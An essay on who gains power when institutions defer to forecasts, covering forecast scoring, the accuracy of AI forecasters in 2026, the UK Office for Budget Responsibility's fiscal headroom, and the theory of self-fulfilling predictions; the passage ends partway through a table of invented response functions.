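# Who gains power when societies defer to forecasts

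## What a forecast is, and how deferring to one gives someone power

A forecast is a claim about what will happen. Governments, markets, armies and voters act on forecasts every day, and they can rarely check the ones that matter most to them. For example, a finance minister may want to cut income tax under a rule that public debt must be falling in five years' time. Whether the rule permits the cut depends on tax revenue in the fifth year, which nobody knows. The minister, the parliament and the lenders therefore all work from one published number, which in Britain comes from the Office for Budget Responsibility, a public body separate from the finance ministry. A slight change in that number can determine whether the cut goes ahead, so the forecasters can influence tax policy without having a vote on it.

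An authoritative forecast is one that people or institutions act on without checking it themselves. They defer to it when they act on it because of who issued it. A law or office procedure may require this, or many people may need to plan around the same figure, but often it is habit. Deference usually makes sense. A legislator cannot rebuild a model of the whole economy, and a bond trader who ignores the central bank's forecast may lose money even when the forecast is wrong, because other traders act on it. But deference also lets whoever can shape the forecast influence what all these people do next.

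### Statistics, estimates, forecasts, projections and scenarios

Public bodies publish statistics, estimates and forecasts, which look alike on the page. A statistic summarises collected data, such as the number of people who told a labour survey in October that they had no job and wanted one. An estimate is a judgement, with a margin of error, about a quantity that nobody has measured in full, such as the national unemployment rate, which statisticians infer from a sample. A forecast is a claim about the future, for example that unemployment will average 5.2 per cent next year.

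A projection is an estimate of what would happen under stated assumptions, for example that unemployment would reach 6 per cent if tax law and the oil price stayed as they are. Its makers do not claim that the assumptions will hold. A scenario describes one possible future in enough detail to plan for, such as a trade war in spring that closes ports and puts one worker in eleven out of a job. It usually has no probability attached.

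The differences matter because an issuer can benefit from blurring them. A ministry can publish a debt projection that assumes spending cuts nobody intends to make, let newspapers report it as a forecast, and later tell critics that it was only a projection. Vague language protects issuers in the same way. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the unusually accurate people he calls superforecasters, told a conference in June 2026 that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20 to 80 per cent (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). He added that experts of high standing have little reason to give numbers, because they could lose their reputation in a numerical contest and could hardly improve it.

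### Scoring a forecast

Once forecasters give numerical probabilities, anyone can score their forecasts. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, the events they give a 70 per cent probability happen about 70 per cent of the time. Tetlock pairs calibration with resolution, the ability to give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that do not. The Brier score reflects both. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better.

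Here are two invented forecasters on five invented questions.

| Event | Happened? | Forecaster A | Squared gap | Forecaster B | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank cuts rates in March | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Budget passes on time | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Opposition wins the by-election | No | 70% | 0.49 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Ceasefire collapses by June | No | 30% | 0.09 | 40% | 0.16 |
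| Unemployment passes 6 per cent | No | 10% | 0.01 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Brier score (average) | | | 0.128 | | 0.240 |

Forecaster B answered 40 per cent to all five questions, and two of the five events happened, so B is perfectly calibrated. B's forecasts are still nearly useless, because they do not help anyone tell one event from another. Always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25, which is barely worse than B's score. Forecaster A scores much better despite badly missing the by-election, which accounts for three quarters of A's total. Five questions are far too few to judge A's calibration.

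The Brier score rewards honesty, but only weakly. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports r, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (r − p)², where lower is better. The second term is zero when r equals p, so an honest report gives the best expected score. But a forecaster who shades the forecast, deliberately reporting 70 per cent instead of a real estimate of 60, adds only 0.01 to the expected score. Even an auditor who knew both numbers would need nearly four hundred independent questions of this kind to distinguish the extra error clearly from luck, so in practice the score cannot reveal a ten-point shift on one important question.

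### Three ways to gain from a forecast that others trust

The most direct gain in power comes from steering what other people do, which means making a forecast accurate, or useful to its issuer, by changing the world instead of learning about it. Carissa Véliz's *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common* tells the story of an astrologer at the court of Louis XI of France who correctly predicted that a certain lady would die within a week. The king reasoned that the man had either murdered her to prove himself right or could see the future, and planned to have servants throw him from a window at a signal. Before giving the signal, the king asked the astrologer how long he would live. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before His Majesty, and the king never gave the signal. The first forecast was steering if the astrologer killed the lady to make it true. The second was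 steering because it frightened the king, who could not check it, into sparing him.

Company earnings are a modern example. Many chief executives are judged heavily on whether they meet the quarterly figure that Wall Street analysts expect, so a manager has reason to hurry a sale or postpone a repair to reach it. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, compared forecasts from the start-up Samaya with the analysts' estimates, and Samaya's were more accurate 40 times out of 50. The analysts' estimates have power over managers because investors defer to them, and would have it whether or not they were the most accurate available.

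People can also gain by knowing a forecast before everyone else. A trader who learns an hour early that the official growth forecast will fall can sell before prices drop. The trader doesn't need to change the forecast, and the trade works as long as other people react to the forecast, whether or not it is right. Some companies that sell AI forecasts also trade on them, which puts them in this position every day.

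People can also use a forecast to justify a decision they have already made. Véliz thinks somebody probably invented the prophecy of Augustus's greatness after he had achieved it, to make his rule look legitimate. The priestesses at Delphi took bribes for politically convenient prophecies, according to Holistic News' *The New Fortune-Tellers Sell Us Fear*. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, expects a milder version, in which defence analysts add a slide with an AI forecast that favours their fighter jet over a rival's. This is easier when forecasts are quick and cheap to produce. An official can ask ten slightly different questions in an afternoon and show the minister only the answer that suits, without falsifying any numbers.

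Several people may be in a position to collect these gains. The issuer chooses the number, the wording and the time of release. Whoever appoints the issuer can pick someone whose sincere views already favour the appointer's interests, and then never has to ask for a change. Suppliers of data or of the underlying model have influence that is harder to see. An error or bias in what they provide passes into every forecast built on it. Whoever chooses the question decides what the public hears about. A transport minister who asks whether a railway will open by 2035 gets a different headline from one who asks whether it will ever earn back its cost. People who see the forecast early have more time to act on it, and can sometimes lobby for changes before publication.

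Tumin and Edelmann (2025), in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, argue that with automated systems it is no longer enough to ask who decided. They also ask who set the system's objectives, who chose its data and who fixed the thresholds at which it triggers an action. They point out that a forecast in the appendix of a report has little effect, while the same forecast connected to an alert or an automatic response determines who gets attention and when. A person who sets the threshold at 30 per cent instead of 50 can change the outcome without changing the forecast.

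### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is a language model that outputs probabilities for future events, usually by using search tools and a fixed research procedure. Alexander tried one built by the company FutureSearch, and its run followed the usual sequence.

A forecast begins with a question precise enough for somebody to settle later. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and Alexander asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system split the research among sub-agents, which are copies of a model that each pursue one part of the problem. After two minutes, three sub-agents had read 16 websites, and the system was investigating, among other things, whether a particular air-cleaning standard could spread to ordinary homes. After five minutes, and at a cost of $8, it put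 the chance at 7 per cent, with four reasons and 212 sources. The reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, the project's own timetable was tight, few people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness, and the United States does not count colds well enough to show that they had halved.

Many systems then combine several estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* sets out one such pipeline, as described by the firm Cassi AI, whose entry led the ForecastBench leaderboard in July 2026. The program writes sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent material and filters out stale or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final number. Combining estimates helps only when the individual estimates are good and do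 not all share the same error. In a Metaculus contest in the summer of 2026, a team of the ten best bots nearly tied with professional forecasters, while a team of all 274 bots lost to them by 12 points per question.

Alexander checked the cold forecast against a rival system, Preseen, which gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster, who gave 5 to 10 per cent depending on how one read the wording. That agreement is reassuring, but nobody will know the right answer until 2040, and forecasters who read the same articles can agree and all be wrong. FutureSearch's answer also included a suggestion to try a softer target, such as a 25 per cent fall by 2035. A charity that wanted an encouraging number could do that and publish only the second result.

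Alexander says a team of human superforecasters would have taken weeks to answer the same question and charged tens of thousands of dollars. Only a few institutions ever paid for such forecasts.

### How accurate AI forecasters are in late 2026

On ordinary questions, the best AI forecasters are now about level with the best humans. The most cited comparison is ForecastBench, a running test by the Forecasting Research Institute. It converts a Brier score, adjusted for question difficulty, into an index using the formula 100 × (1 − √Brier). Perfect forecasts score 100, and answering 50 per cent every time scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reported 68.9 for the typical superforecaster and 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored just over 61. An index score of 68.9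 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097, so even the best forecasters are far from perfect.

The near-tie comes with a large caveat, because the two groups answered different questions. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and the AI systems are forecasting now, so the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them, and it concedes that the adjustment grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the human scores came from people working largely alone with little updating, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has a stake in the result, but the objection is sound, and the institute itself planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

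Another doubt is how much the AI systems add. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, where people trade contracts or pool forecasts, and the forecasters see the current price or crowd forecast before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) recomputed the scores on those questions and found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they were shown. ForecastBench's own plain models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while simply repeating the price would have scored about 71. Cassi's system and the superforecasters both scored higher than that, but neither lead remains statistically significant after correcting for 527 tests. This matters to a buyer for control as well as accuracy, because anyone who can move a market price can also move an AI forecast that relies on it.

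Contests in which humans and machines answer the same questions at the same time avoid the problem of dates. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a seasonal cup open to both, and in September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). On 20 August, before the cup ended, a bot called laertes was first with 661 points, against 621 for the best human, and bots held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

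Metaculus also matches a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. In the latest round, published on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the professionals won by 0.26 points a question, a margin easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20. Four of the ten professionals finished above every bot in the latest round. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general chatbots only about six months behind the specialised systems, so forecasting at this level will soon be available in products that more than a billion people already use. AI forecasters remain weaker on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if somebody takes a stated action.

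### Who gains when forecasts become cheap

In *Prophecy* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Véliz argues that "predictions are often power moves disguised as quests for knowledge" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews' *Prophecy*). Véliz reasons that the future does not exist yet, so no statement about it can be a fact, and a prediction must do something other than state one. In an interview with Warburton, *The best books on Prophecy*, Véliz calls a prediction a speech act close to a veiled command. For example, announcing that programmers will soon have no work tells students not to study programming. People who ask for predictions are often anxious, and they give power over themselves to whoever answers. A prediction about people, unlike one about rain, also tends to bring about what it describes, because it changes what they expect. Véliz concludes that when predictions about people become more accurate,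 the predictors are determining behaviour rather than discovering it. The extreme case is a prisoner, whose whereabouts tomorrow are easy to forecast because someone else controls them.

The Philosopher's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026) disputes the argument's first step with the example that two plus two will still equal four tomorrow. This dispute matters little, since a forecast can influence people whether or not philosophers count it as a fact. The argument's conclusion is its weak point, because accuracy can rise through learning alone. Bots on Metaculus closed a gap of 20 points in about a year without gaining any influence over the events they forecast. Predictions about people can also help to defeat themselves, as in Véliz's own example of Muhammad Ali, whose boast before the 1971 fight spurred Joe Frazier to win it. The argument still supports a narrower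 but serious conclusion, that a forecast about people gives its issuer power when those people believe it and act on it, and that the issuer's accuracy record will not show whether they did.

Alexander takes nearly the opposite view. Until now only rich institutions could buy a first-rate forecast, but an $8 one lets a voter, a small charity or an opposition party ask the same questions as a ministry. Alexander compares the change to going from hiring a scribe to sending a tweet. Some of this is already happening. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, with their reasoning, alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community. Anyone can now see where an official or an expert disagrees with the other forecasts and ask why.

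Cheap AI forecasts let more people ask for a forecast, but only a few organizations make them. Harford notes that the systems belong to some of the world's most powerful companies, and Alexander concedes that a company might be biased or a government might force bias on it. Alexander also thinks that people will suspect a machine of partisanship less readily than they suspect a person. If that is right, a slanted AI forecast would be more effective than a slanted human one. People who use cheap forecasts to check the authoritative one, rather than simply defer to a new source, weaken the old issuer's power, but only if the cheap forecasts do not all rest on the same few models and articles.

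Two AI forecasters put the chance of a verified treaty between the United States and China to slow AI at 1 and 2.2 per cent. Alexander, a blogger whose movement had just committed its money and energy to that cause, set the numbers aside on the grounds that such systems are not good at this kind of question. That may well have been right, but a department whose rules tie its spending to the forecast would not be free to overrule it in this way.

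## Finding out what depends on a forecast

An analyst can find out whether a forecast gives anyone power by listing the decisions that would change if the forecast changed. For each decision, the analyst should record the threshold at which it would change, how far the current forecast is from that threshold, and who has the last word. Suppose a ministry releases emergency training money when forecast unemployment reaches 5.5 per cent. If the forecast is 5.4 per cent, a forecaster can release the money by rounding up. If it is 4.1 per cent, releasing the money would require a change too large to hide.

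The list should also record why each decision-maker follows the forecast, because that determines what it would take to stop following it. People defer because of law, procedure, coordination or habit, and the evidence is different for each.

### Law, procedure, coordination and habit

Deference by law is the easiest kind to prove because the wording of a statute, charter or contract names the forecast or its issuer. Some of these texts make a payment depend automatically on the forecast figure. Others only require somebody to publish a verdict and leave ministers to decide how to respond.

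An office procedure can have much the same effect without legal force. Officials open a template that already contains the forecast, or the timetable makes it due before the meeting at which ministers choose. The evidence is in timetables, spreadsheets and submissions, and especially in the order in which documents reached the minister. If officials dropped options that did not fit the forecast before the minister saw any of them, the forecast had already shaped the choice.

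People coordinate on a forecast when each follows it because the others do. A bond trader, for example, can't ignore the central bank's forecast if other traders act on it. If bond prices jump as soon as the bank publishes its forecast, but didn't respond to an equally careful private forecast a week earlier, that is better evidence of coordination than the jump alone. The jump alone doesn't prove coordination, because traders may simply have learned something from the forecast.

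If no rule, template or need to match other people explains why someone relies on a forecast, the remaining explanation is habit. For example, an editor prints the official growth figure because the paper always has. Interviews are poor evidence of habit because most people will say they weighed the number, so an experiment can show more.

One test is to imagine that a rival body publishes a different forecast, made with equal care. If a law names the old forecast, the rival has no effect until parliament amends the law. If a procedure uses the old forecast, a head of department can switch by editing a template. Lenders who coordinate on the old forecast will switch only if they expect other lenders to switch. A reader who follows it by habit may switch after one persuasive article.

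### The Office for Budget Responsibility

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) benefits from all four kinds of deference. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) describes its legal position, which comes from the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011. The OBR has a duty to report on the sustainability of the public finances and a right to any government information it reasonably needs. The three members of its Budget Responsibility Committee are responsible for its judgements. The Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, nominates the committee's chair, but MPs on the Treasury Committee can veto the appointment or dismissal of any of the three. The OBR must publish a five-year forecast twice a year and judge at least once a year whether the government is likely to meet its fiscal rules. Among comparable bodies, only the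 Belgian and Dutch ones also produce their government's official forecast, while many others publish alternative forecasts.

The Treasury writes the rules in the Charter for Budget Responsibility, and the OBR judges whether the government is meeting them. The main rule, the fiscal mandate, requires a surplus on the current budget in the financial year 2029-30. The current budget is the government's receipts minus its day-to-day spending, which includes wear and tear on public assets but not new investment. After this year, the target year will always be three years ahead. Supplementary rules require a broad measure of debt to fall as a share of the economy and cap welfare spending.

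The Act makes the OBR the judge, but no tax rise or spending cut follows automatically from its verdict. In October 2026 the OBR expected welfare spending to exceed the cap in 2029-30 by £3 billion, even after the permitted margin. The OBR is not due to formally assess the cap until the first Budget of the next parliament, so ministers can leave the expected breach unaddressed until then.

The procedure puts more pressure on ministers than the law does. On 18 September, according to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), the OBR sent the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, its final forecast before any new policies. The Treasury replied with a first package of policies on 25 September and sent further decisions on 9 and 20 October. Ministers therefore knew how much room the forecast gave them when they settled the Budget, which was published on 28 October.

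The Treasury also influences this timetable. In 2025 the OBR sent the Chancellor three rounds of its pre-policy fiscal forecast, but in 2026, at the Treasury's request, it sent only one. The OBR also agreed to close its economic forecast earlier, which gave ministers a steadier but older number. It used energy prices from the ten working days to 19 August. By the time it finished the report, oil and gas futures were close to their highest since the Middle East conflict began.

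Lenders may coordinate on the forecast too. Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026), in *The OBR*, the Resolution Foundation think tank's evidence to MPs, argue that independent fiscal institutions reduce what governments pay to borrow. If so, even a chancellor who disbelieves the OBR has a reason to respect its forecast, though borrowing costs could fall either because lenders coordinate on the number or because they learn from it. The OBR's name alone does not give a forecast this effect. Two members of the OBR's committee, David Miles and Tom Josephs, said that a ten-year forecast would be less credible and might not affect bond investors, according to City AM's *OBR chiefs warn jostling Labour MPs against fiscal rules change*.

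Commentators seem to defer mostly by habit. Freedman (2026), in *The icebergs ahead*, calls the forecast the one part of a budget that governments "can't control or leak in advance", and uses it to work out which decisions ministers are putting off. This overstates the forecast's independence, because the OBR has to take the government's stated plans as given. In November 2025 the government planned to freeze fuel duty until September 2026 and then raise it. The October 2026 forecast assumes that the rise will come in July 2027. The OBR points out that without the planned rises, the government would meet its main rule by £10 billion instead of £15 billion. A chancellor can therefore improve the forecast by promising a tax rise and later postponing it.

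### Headroom

Headroom is the margin by which the forecast meets a fiscal rule. In October 2026 the OBR expected receipts of £1,513 billion in 2029-30 and day-to-day spending, including wear and tear, of about £1,499 billion. That left headroom of £14.5 billion against the mandate. A 1 per cent error in either total would be enough to remove it.

Small changes in growth can do the same. The OBR estimates that if the cash value of the economy grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly from 2027-28, the current budget would be £5 billion worse in 2029-30. Rough arithmetic gives almost the same answer:

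1. After three years of slower growth, the economy is about 0.3 per cent smaller.
2. The OBR expects it to be worth £3,543 billion in 2029-30, so the loss is nearly £11 billion.
3. The government collects about 43 per cent of national income, so it loses roughly £4.5 billion in receipts.
4. Departments have budgets fixed in cash, so spending hardly falls and most of the loss goes into the deficit.

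If growth were 0.3 points a year lower, the loss would be about £15 billion and the headroom would be gone.

Much of the growth forecast depends on productivity, the amount workers produce in an hour. The OBR is unsure even of past productivity, because the Office for National Statistics has revised its figures for hours worked. The October forecast assumes that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by the medium term, an effect the OBR calls highly uncertain. By the same arithmetic, the full boost would be worth about £10 billion in 2029-30 if it began in 2027-28. The boost builds up gradually, so the true figure is smaller, but some of the headroom depends on a forecast about AI.

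The OBR also decides which policies' effects to include in its forecast. It judged that the Employment Rights Act 2025 would probably reduce the economy's capacity, but made no adjustment because the size of the effect was too uncertain. It kept its judgement that the planning reforms of 2024 would raise housebuilding. Both choices made the government's finances look better. Both may well be right, but a reader who looked only at the headroom would not know about them.

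The uncertainty is much larger than the £15 billion of headroom. Since 2010 the median gap between the OBR's three-year-ahead borrowing forecasts and the outcome has been £34 billion. The OBR puts the chance of meeting the mandate at 56 per cent. With no headroom the chance would be about 50 per cent, because the central forecast lies in the middle of the possible outcomes, so the £15 billion adds roughly six percentage points. The government would need £50 billion of headroom for a 70 per cent chance. These differences don't affect the legal verdict, because the OBR uses its central forecast to judge whether a rule is met.

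### What the productivity downgrade changed

In March 2025 the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, made £14 billion of cuts to meet her fiscal rules, leaving £9.9 billion of headroom. A week later Richard Hughes, then the OBR's chair, told MPs that small changes in the forecast might now require changes in policy, according to City AM's *OBR chair*.

That November the OBR cut its forecast of medium-term productivity growth from 1.3 to 1.0 per cent a year, because productivity had repeatedly fallen short of its forecasts. Its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) estimates that the downgrade alone could have reduced revenue by about £16 billion in 2029-30, more than all the headroom Reeves had.

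Other revisions raised forecast revenue. The OBR now expected higher inflation and wages, with more of the national income going to pay, taxed at about 40 per cent, and less to company profits, taxed at about 17 per cent. Because income tax thresholds were frozen, rising pay also brought in more tax. Before any new policy, forecast revenue in 2029-30 was therefore £16 billion higher than in March, despite the downgrade. But forecast spending rose by £22 billion, mainly on welfare, debt interest, councils and departments, so headroom fell from £10 billion to £4 billion.

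Reeves then raised taxes by £26 billion in 2029-30 and spending by £11 billion. The largest tax measure, a longer freeze on personal thresholds, contributes to about 920,000 more people paying the higher rate. The figures do not support blaming the downgrade for these rises, because Reeves would still have met the mandate with £4 billion to spare without any new measures. Much of the extra tax paid for new spending, including the reversal of earlier welfare cuts, and much of the rest raised the headroom to £22 billion.

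The downgrade still had a large effect on the Budget. If the OBR had kept its old assumption and changed nothing else, headroom before new policies would have been about £20 billion, and Reeves could have reached the same £22 billion with about £16 billion less in tax. If the OBR had assumed growth of 0.5 per cent a year, similar to the record of the previous 15 years, the government would have missed the mandate by £6 billion even after the tax rises. The same Budget could have produced anything from a £6 billion shortfall to a surplus of about £38 billion, depending on which of these three rates the committee chose.

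The table follows the headroom for 2029-30 through to the Budget of October 2026, and separates changes in the forecast from changes in policy.

| Event | Change (£ billion) | Headroom (£ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 forecast | | 10 |
| Forecast revisions to November 2025 | −6 | 4 |
| November 2025 Budget | +18 | 22 |
| Forecast revisions to March 2026 | +8 | 30 |
| Policies announced by March 2026 | −6 | 24 |
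| Forecast revisions to October 2026 | −11 | 13 |
| October 2026 Budget | +2 | 15 |

When the forecast improved by £8 billion, new policies used up £6 billion of the gain. This fits the economist Ben Zaranko's complaint to a House of Lords committee that governments treat forecast variations as "money to spend". Care England's *The UKs fiscal framework* (2025) summarises the evidence. Zaranko added that rolling targets let governments promise implausible restraint in later years, and that ministers come to prefer policies whose effects the OBR can measure over smaller or more innovative ones. Another witness, Helen Miller, said that officials spend too much time gaming the OBR's methods for costing policies. The single episode in the table does not prove that the better forecast caused the extra spending, since the government may have planned those policies anyway.

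The £11 billion loss in 2026 came mostly from higher interest rates and inflation. A new Chancellor responded with only £2 billion of improvements and let the headroom shrink, but the government still met its main rule.

### The early release of the November 2025 forecast

On 26 November 2025 the OBR's report appeared online before Reeves had announced the Budget. *Budget 25* (Brusnahan, 2025) reported the growth forecast and the new headroom that day and called the early release an "unprecedented leak". The OBR swiftly took the report down, but anyone who found it in time could read market-sensitive figures before Parliament heard them. Normally only people on an agreed list see the report early. In 2026 the Chancellor and a group of advisers and officials received a near-final draft six days before publication, and the OBR published their names.

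Hughes resigned in a letter dated 1 December. The Treasury Committee records a resignation, though City AM later called it a sacking. The committee opened an inquiry into the OBR on 12 December. The Treasury then took more than six months to nominate a successor, and the committee approved Jonathan Haskel in July 2026. In the meantime, the OBR published its March forecast without a permanent chair. A government can weaken a forecaster by leaving a post empty, whether or not it means to. The OBR's *Headline news* (2026) reports that in June the office published its response to the error, including an interim arrangement to publish through both the government's website and its own.

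### Whether the OBR has too much power

The OBR's critics had complained about its forecasts and its power before the leak. Davies (2026), in *headroom on the headroom*, argues that chancellors swing between a "war chest" and a "black hole" every six months in response to noise. Headroom is one huge forecast subtracted from another, so changes in it are mostly forecast error. These errors have to be random, because a forecaster who could predict the next revision would have included it already. Davies argues that the swings fall mostly on public investment, since running costs are hard to cut, and that stopping and starting investment wastes money. Davies (2026), in *a question of capacity*, adds that the office cannot take in all the information relevant to the path of government debt, and that two reports a year are a poor way to communicate what it does know.

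The Treasury Committee's report of September 2026 rejects fundamental reform. In *Don’t shoot the messenger* (2026), the committee's announcement of the report, its chair, Meg Hillier, denies that the OBR is "a wielder of dark powers". Hillier says the forecasts matter so much because governments operate on "razor-thin margins", and chancellors choose those margins. The committee finds that calls for reform often come from a wish to spend more. It recommends an additional ten-year forecast, with no bearing on the fiscal rules, so that governments can show the long-term return on investment. Hardly any decisions would depend on this forecast at first.

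Much of the evidence supports Hillier. Chancellors since 2010 have kept average headroom of nearly £30 billion, twice the current amount. They also change the rules so often that, according to City AM's *Made to be broken?*, Hughes told MPs "my heart sinks" whenever discussion of new ones begins. In 2026 the headroom absorbed an £11 billion loss without emergency cuts. Davies points out that fiscal results have been worse since the OBR began work in 2010, but this doesn't settle the matter, because the same years include a pandemic and two energy shocks. Since October 2024 the main rule has excluded investment, so cutting investment no longer creates headroom against it, although the debt rule still gives ministers a reason to cut.

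Hillier's reply is incomplete. Chancellors choose how much headroom to leave, but three unelected economists can use up all of it by changing their judgement about productivity. On the OBR's current figures, headroom of £15 billion disappears if forecast growth falls by about 0.3 percentage points a year, and headroom of £30 billion disappears at about 0.6. A chancellor who leaves little headroom therefore gives the OBR more influence without any change in the law. In an April 2026 report, a House of Lords committee found that low headroom leads to speculation about new measures and a preoccupation with the headroom figure itself, according to Wired-GOV's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published*.

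The practical disagreement is about whether chancellors will ever hold larger margins. The OBR can stay as it is if they will, but otherwise blaming them will not stop the swings, and it makes more sense to change how the rules use the forecast. The government has already done some of this. The target year is now three years away, rather than the four or five common under earlier rules, and the OBR published its March 2026 forecast without formally assessing whether the government was meeting the rules.

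### Testing whether staff defer to an AI forecast

Laws will not mention most of the AI forecasters that public bodies buy. Staff will defer to them through procedure, once somebody adds their forecasts to a template, or out of habit. A buyer can find the procedure by reading the template, but needs an experiment to detect the habit.

A simple experiment asks officials for a probability, shows them a forecast and then asks again. The weight they give to the forecast is

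weight = (second answer − first answer) ÷ (forecast − first answer).

An official who starts with an estimate of 30 per cent, sees a forecast of 60 and moves to 45 has given the forecast a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the official ignored the forecast, and a weight of 1 means the official adopted it.

A good forecast should change people's minds, so a high weight is not a fault in itself. To isolate deference, the experimenter shows everyone the same number and tells a randomly chosen half that it came from the AI system and the rest that it came from a junior colleague. If the first group gives it an average weight of 0.5 and the second 0.3, the difference of 0.2 is due to the stated source.

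The experimenter should also move some forecasts, again chosen at random, by 20 points in the wrong direction, and supply the reasons and sources as usual. Officials who check the reasoning will give these altered forecasts less weight. If officials still give them a weight of 0.5, anyone who can shift a forecast by 20 points can shift the officials' judgement by 10. That may be enough to cross a threshold such as the one for the training money.

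Experimenters should run these tests in practice exercises, not live decisions, and tell the officials afterwards which forecasts were false. The results may understate deference, because people who know they are being tested tend to check more carefully than they would on a busy workday.

### A checklist for an AI forecast

1. List every decision that uses the forecast, including automatic alerts and templates, and name the person responsible for each.
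2. Find the value at which each decision would flip, and measure how far the current forecast is from it.
3. Run the same question several times, with small changes to its wording, its date and the sources supplied. If the answers vary by more than the distance to the threshold, whoever controls those details can control the decision.
4. Write down the assumptions that move the forecast most, who chose them, and what the forecast would be under another reasonable choice.
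5. Ask whether the office would act on the same number from a different source. If not, identify the law, procedure, need to coordinate or habit that explains why.
6. Find out who sees the forecast early, who sets the date after which it takes in no new information, and who can ask for another run.
7. Give staff some deliberately wrong forecasts in a practice exercise and count how many they catch.
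8. Make one real decision without the forecast, and see whether anyone in the office still knows how.

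## Testing whether a published forecast changes the outcome

Once an analyst knows which decisions depend on a forecast, the next step is to find out whether those decisions change the event. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money, causing the failure. A correct forecast may therefore reflect good judgement, or it may have caused what it predicted.

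### Morgenstern's objection

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this problem makes economic forecasting impossible. In the 1920s, the Harvard Economic Service tried to forecast the economy by looking for regular patterns in three curves labelled A, B and C. Morgenstern thought the economy was too complex for such patterns, but his deeper objection was that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure", a phrase that *Morgenstern Dismissed Harvard's ABC Curves Saying Economic Forecasting Is Inherently Impossible* (2019) quotes from Walter Friedman's history of forecasting.

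Suppose forecasters announce that wheat will be expensive next autumn. Farmers plant more, and the price falls. If the forecasters allow for this and announce a low price instead, farmers plant less and the price rises. Morgenstern compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty each trying to guess what the other will do, including what the other has guessed. The problem is worse in an economy, where far more than two people are guessing. Morgenstern believed that forecasters of natural events did not face it.

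### The answer of 1954

Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a paper the same year, showed that Morgenstern's conclusion does not follow. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, and Simon studied election forecasts. They accepted that publishing a forecast can change events, and asked whether some forecast would still be right after everyone had reacted to it.

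Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, set out the argument with a response function, the rule that links each forecast that could be published to the outcome that would follow. If p is the published probability of an event, R(p) is the probability that the event then happens. A forecast is stable if R(p) = p, which means that it still comes true after publication. The proof that a stable forecast exists takes five steps:

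1. For every possible forecast, take the gap R(p) − p between the probability that would result and the probability published.
2. If the forecaster publishes 0, the gap is zero or positive, because no probability is below 0.
3. If the forecaster publishes 1, the gap is zero or negative, because no probability is above 1.
4. If R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, the gap cannot get from positive to negative without passing through zero.
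5. Where the gap is zero, R(p) = p, and that forecast is stable.

Simon's version can be drawn as a square, with the published forecast along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge that stays within the square must touch the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Wherever they touch, the forecast is stable because it equals the resulting probability. Likewise, the wheat market has some intermediate price that, once announced, leads farmers to plant just enough to make it correct.

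The proof shows that a stable forecast exists, but not how to find one. The forecaster needs to know the response function, including how far people will believe the forecast, and Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a forecaster may never learn this. Palacio-Vera also describes how the economist Rothschild extended the argument to farm prices in 1964. In his version, imperfect public forecasts stopped the price from ever settling.

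Using a richer model, Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless forecasters use a very narrow class of data, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating cases have at least one correct forecast. Morgenstern was therefore wrong that publishing a forecast always makes it wrong, though people are harder to forecast than the weather, as he claimed.

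### Three response functions

The three invented cases below have differently shaped response functions. The table gives the probability of each event after a forecaster publishes the figure in the left-hand column. A forecast is stable when the published figure matches the resulting probability.

| Published forecast | Airline survives the year | Run on the bank | Hospitals overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
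| 10% | 26% | 10% | 80% |
| 30% | 38% | 10% | 80% |
| 45% | 47% | 30% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 55% | 53% | 70% | 20% |
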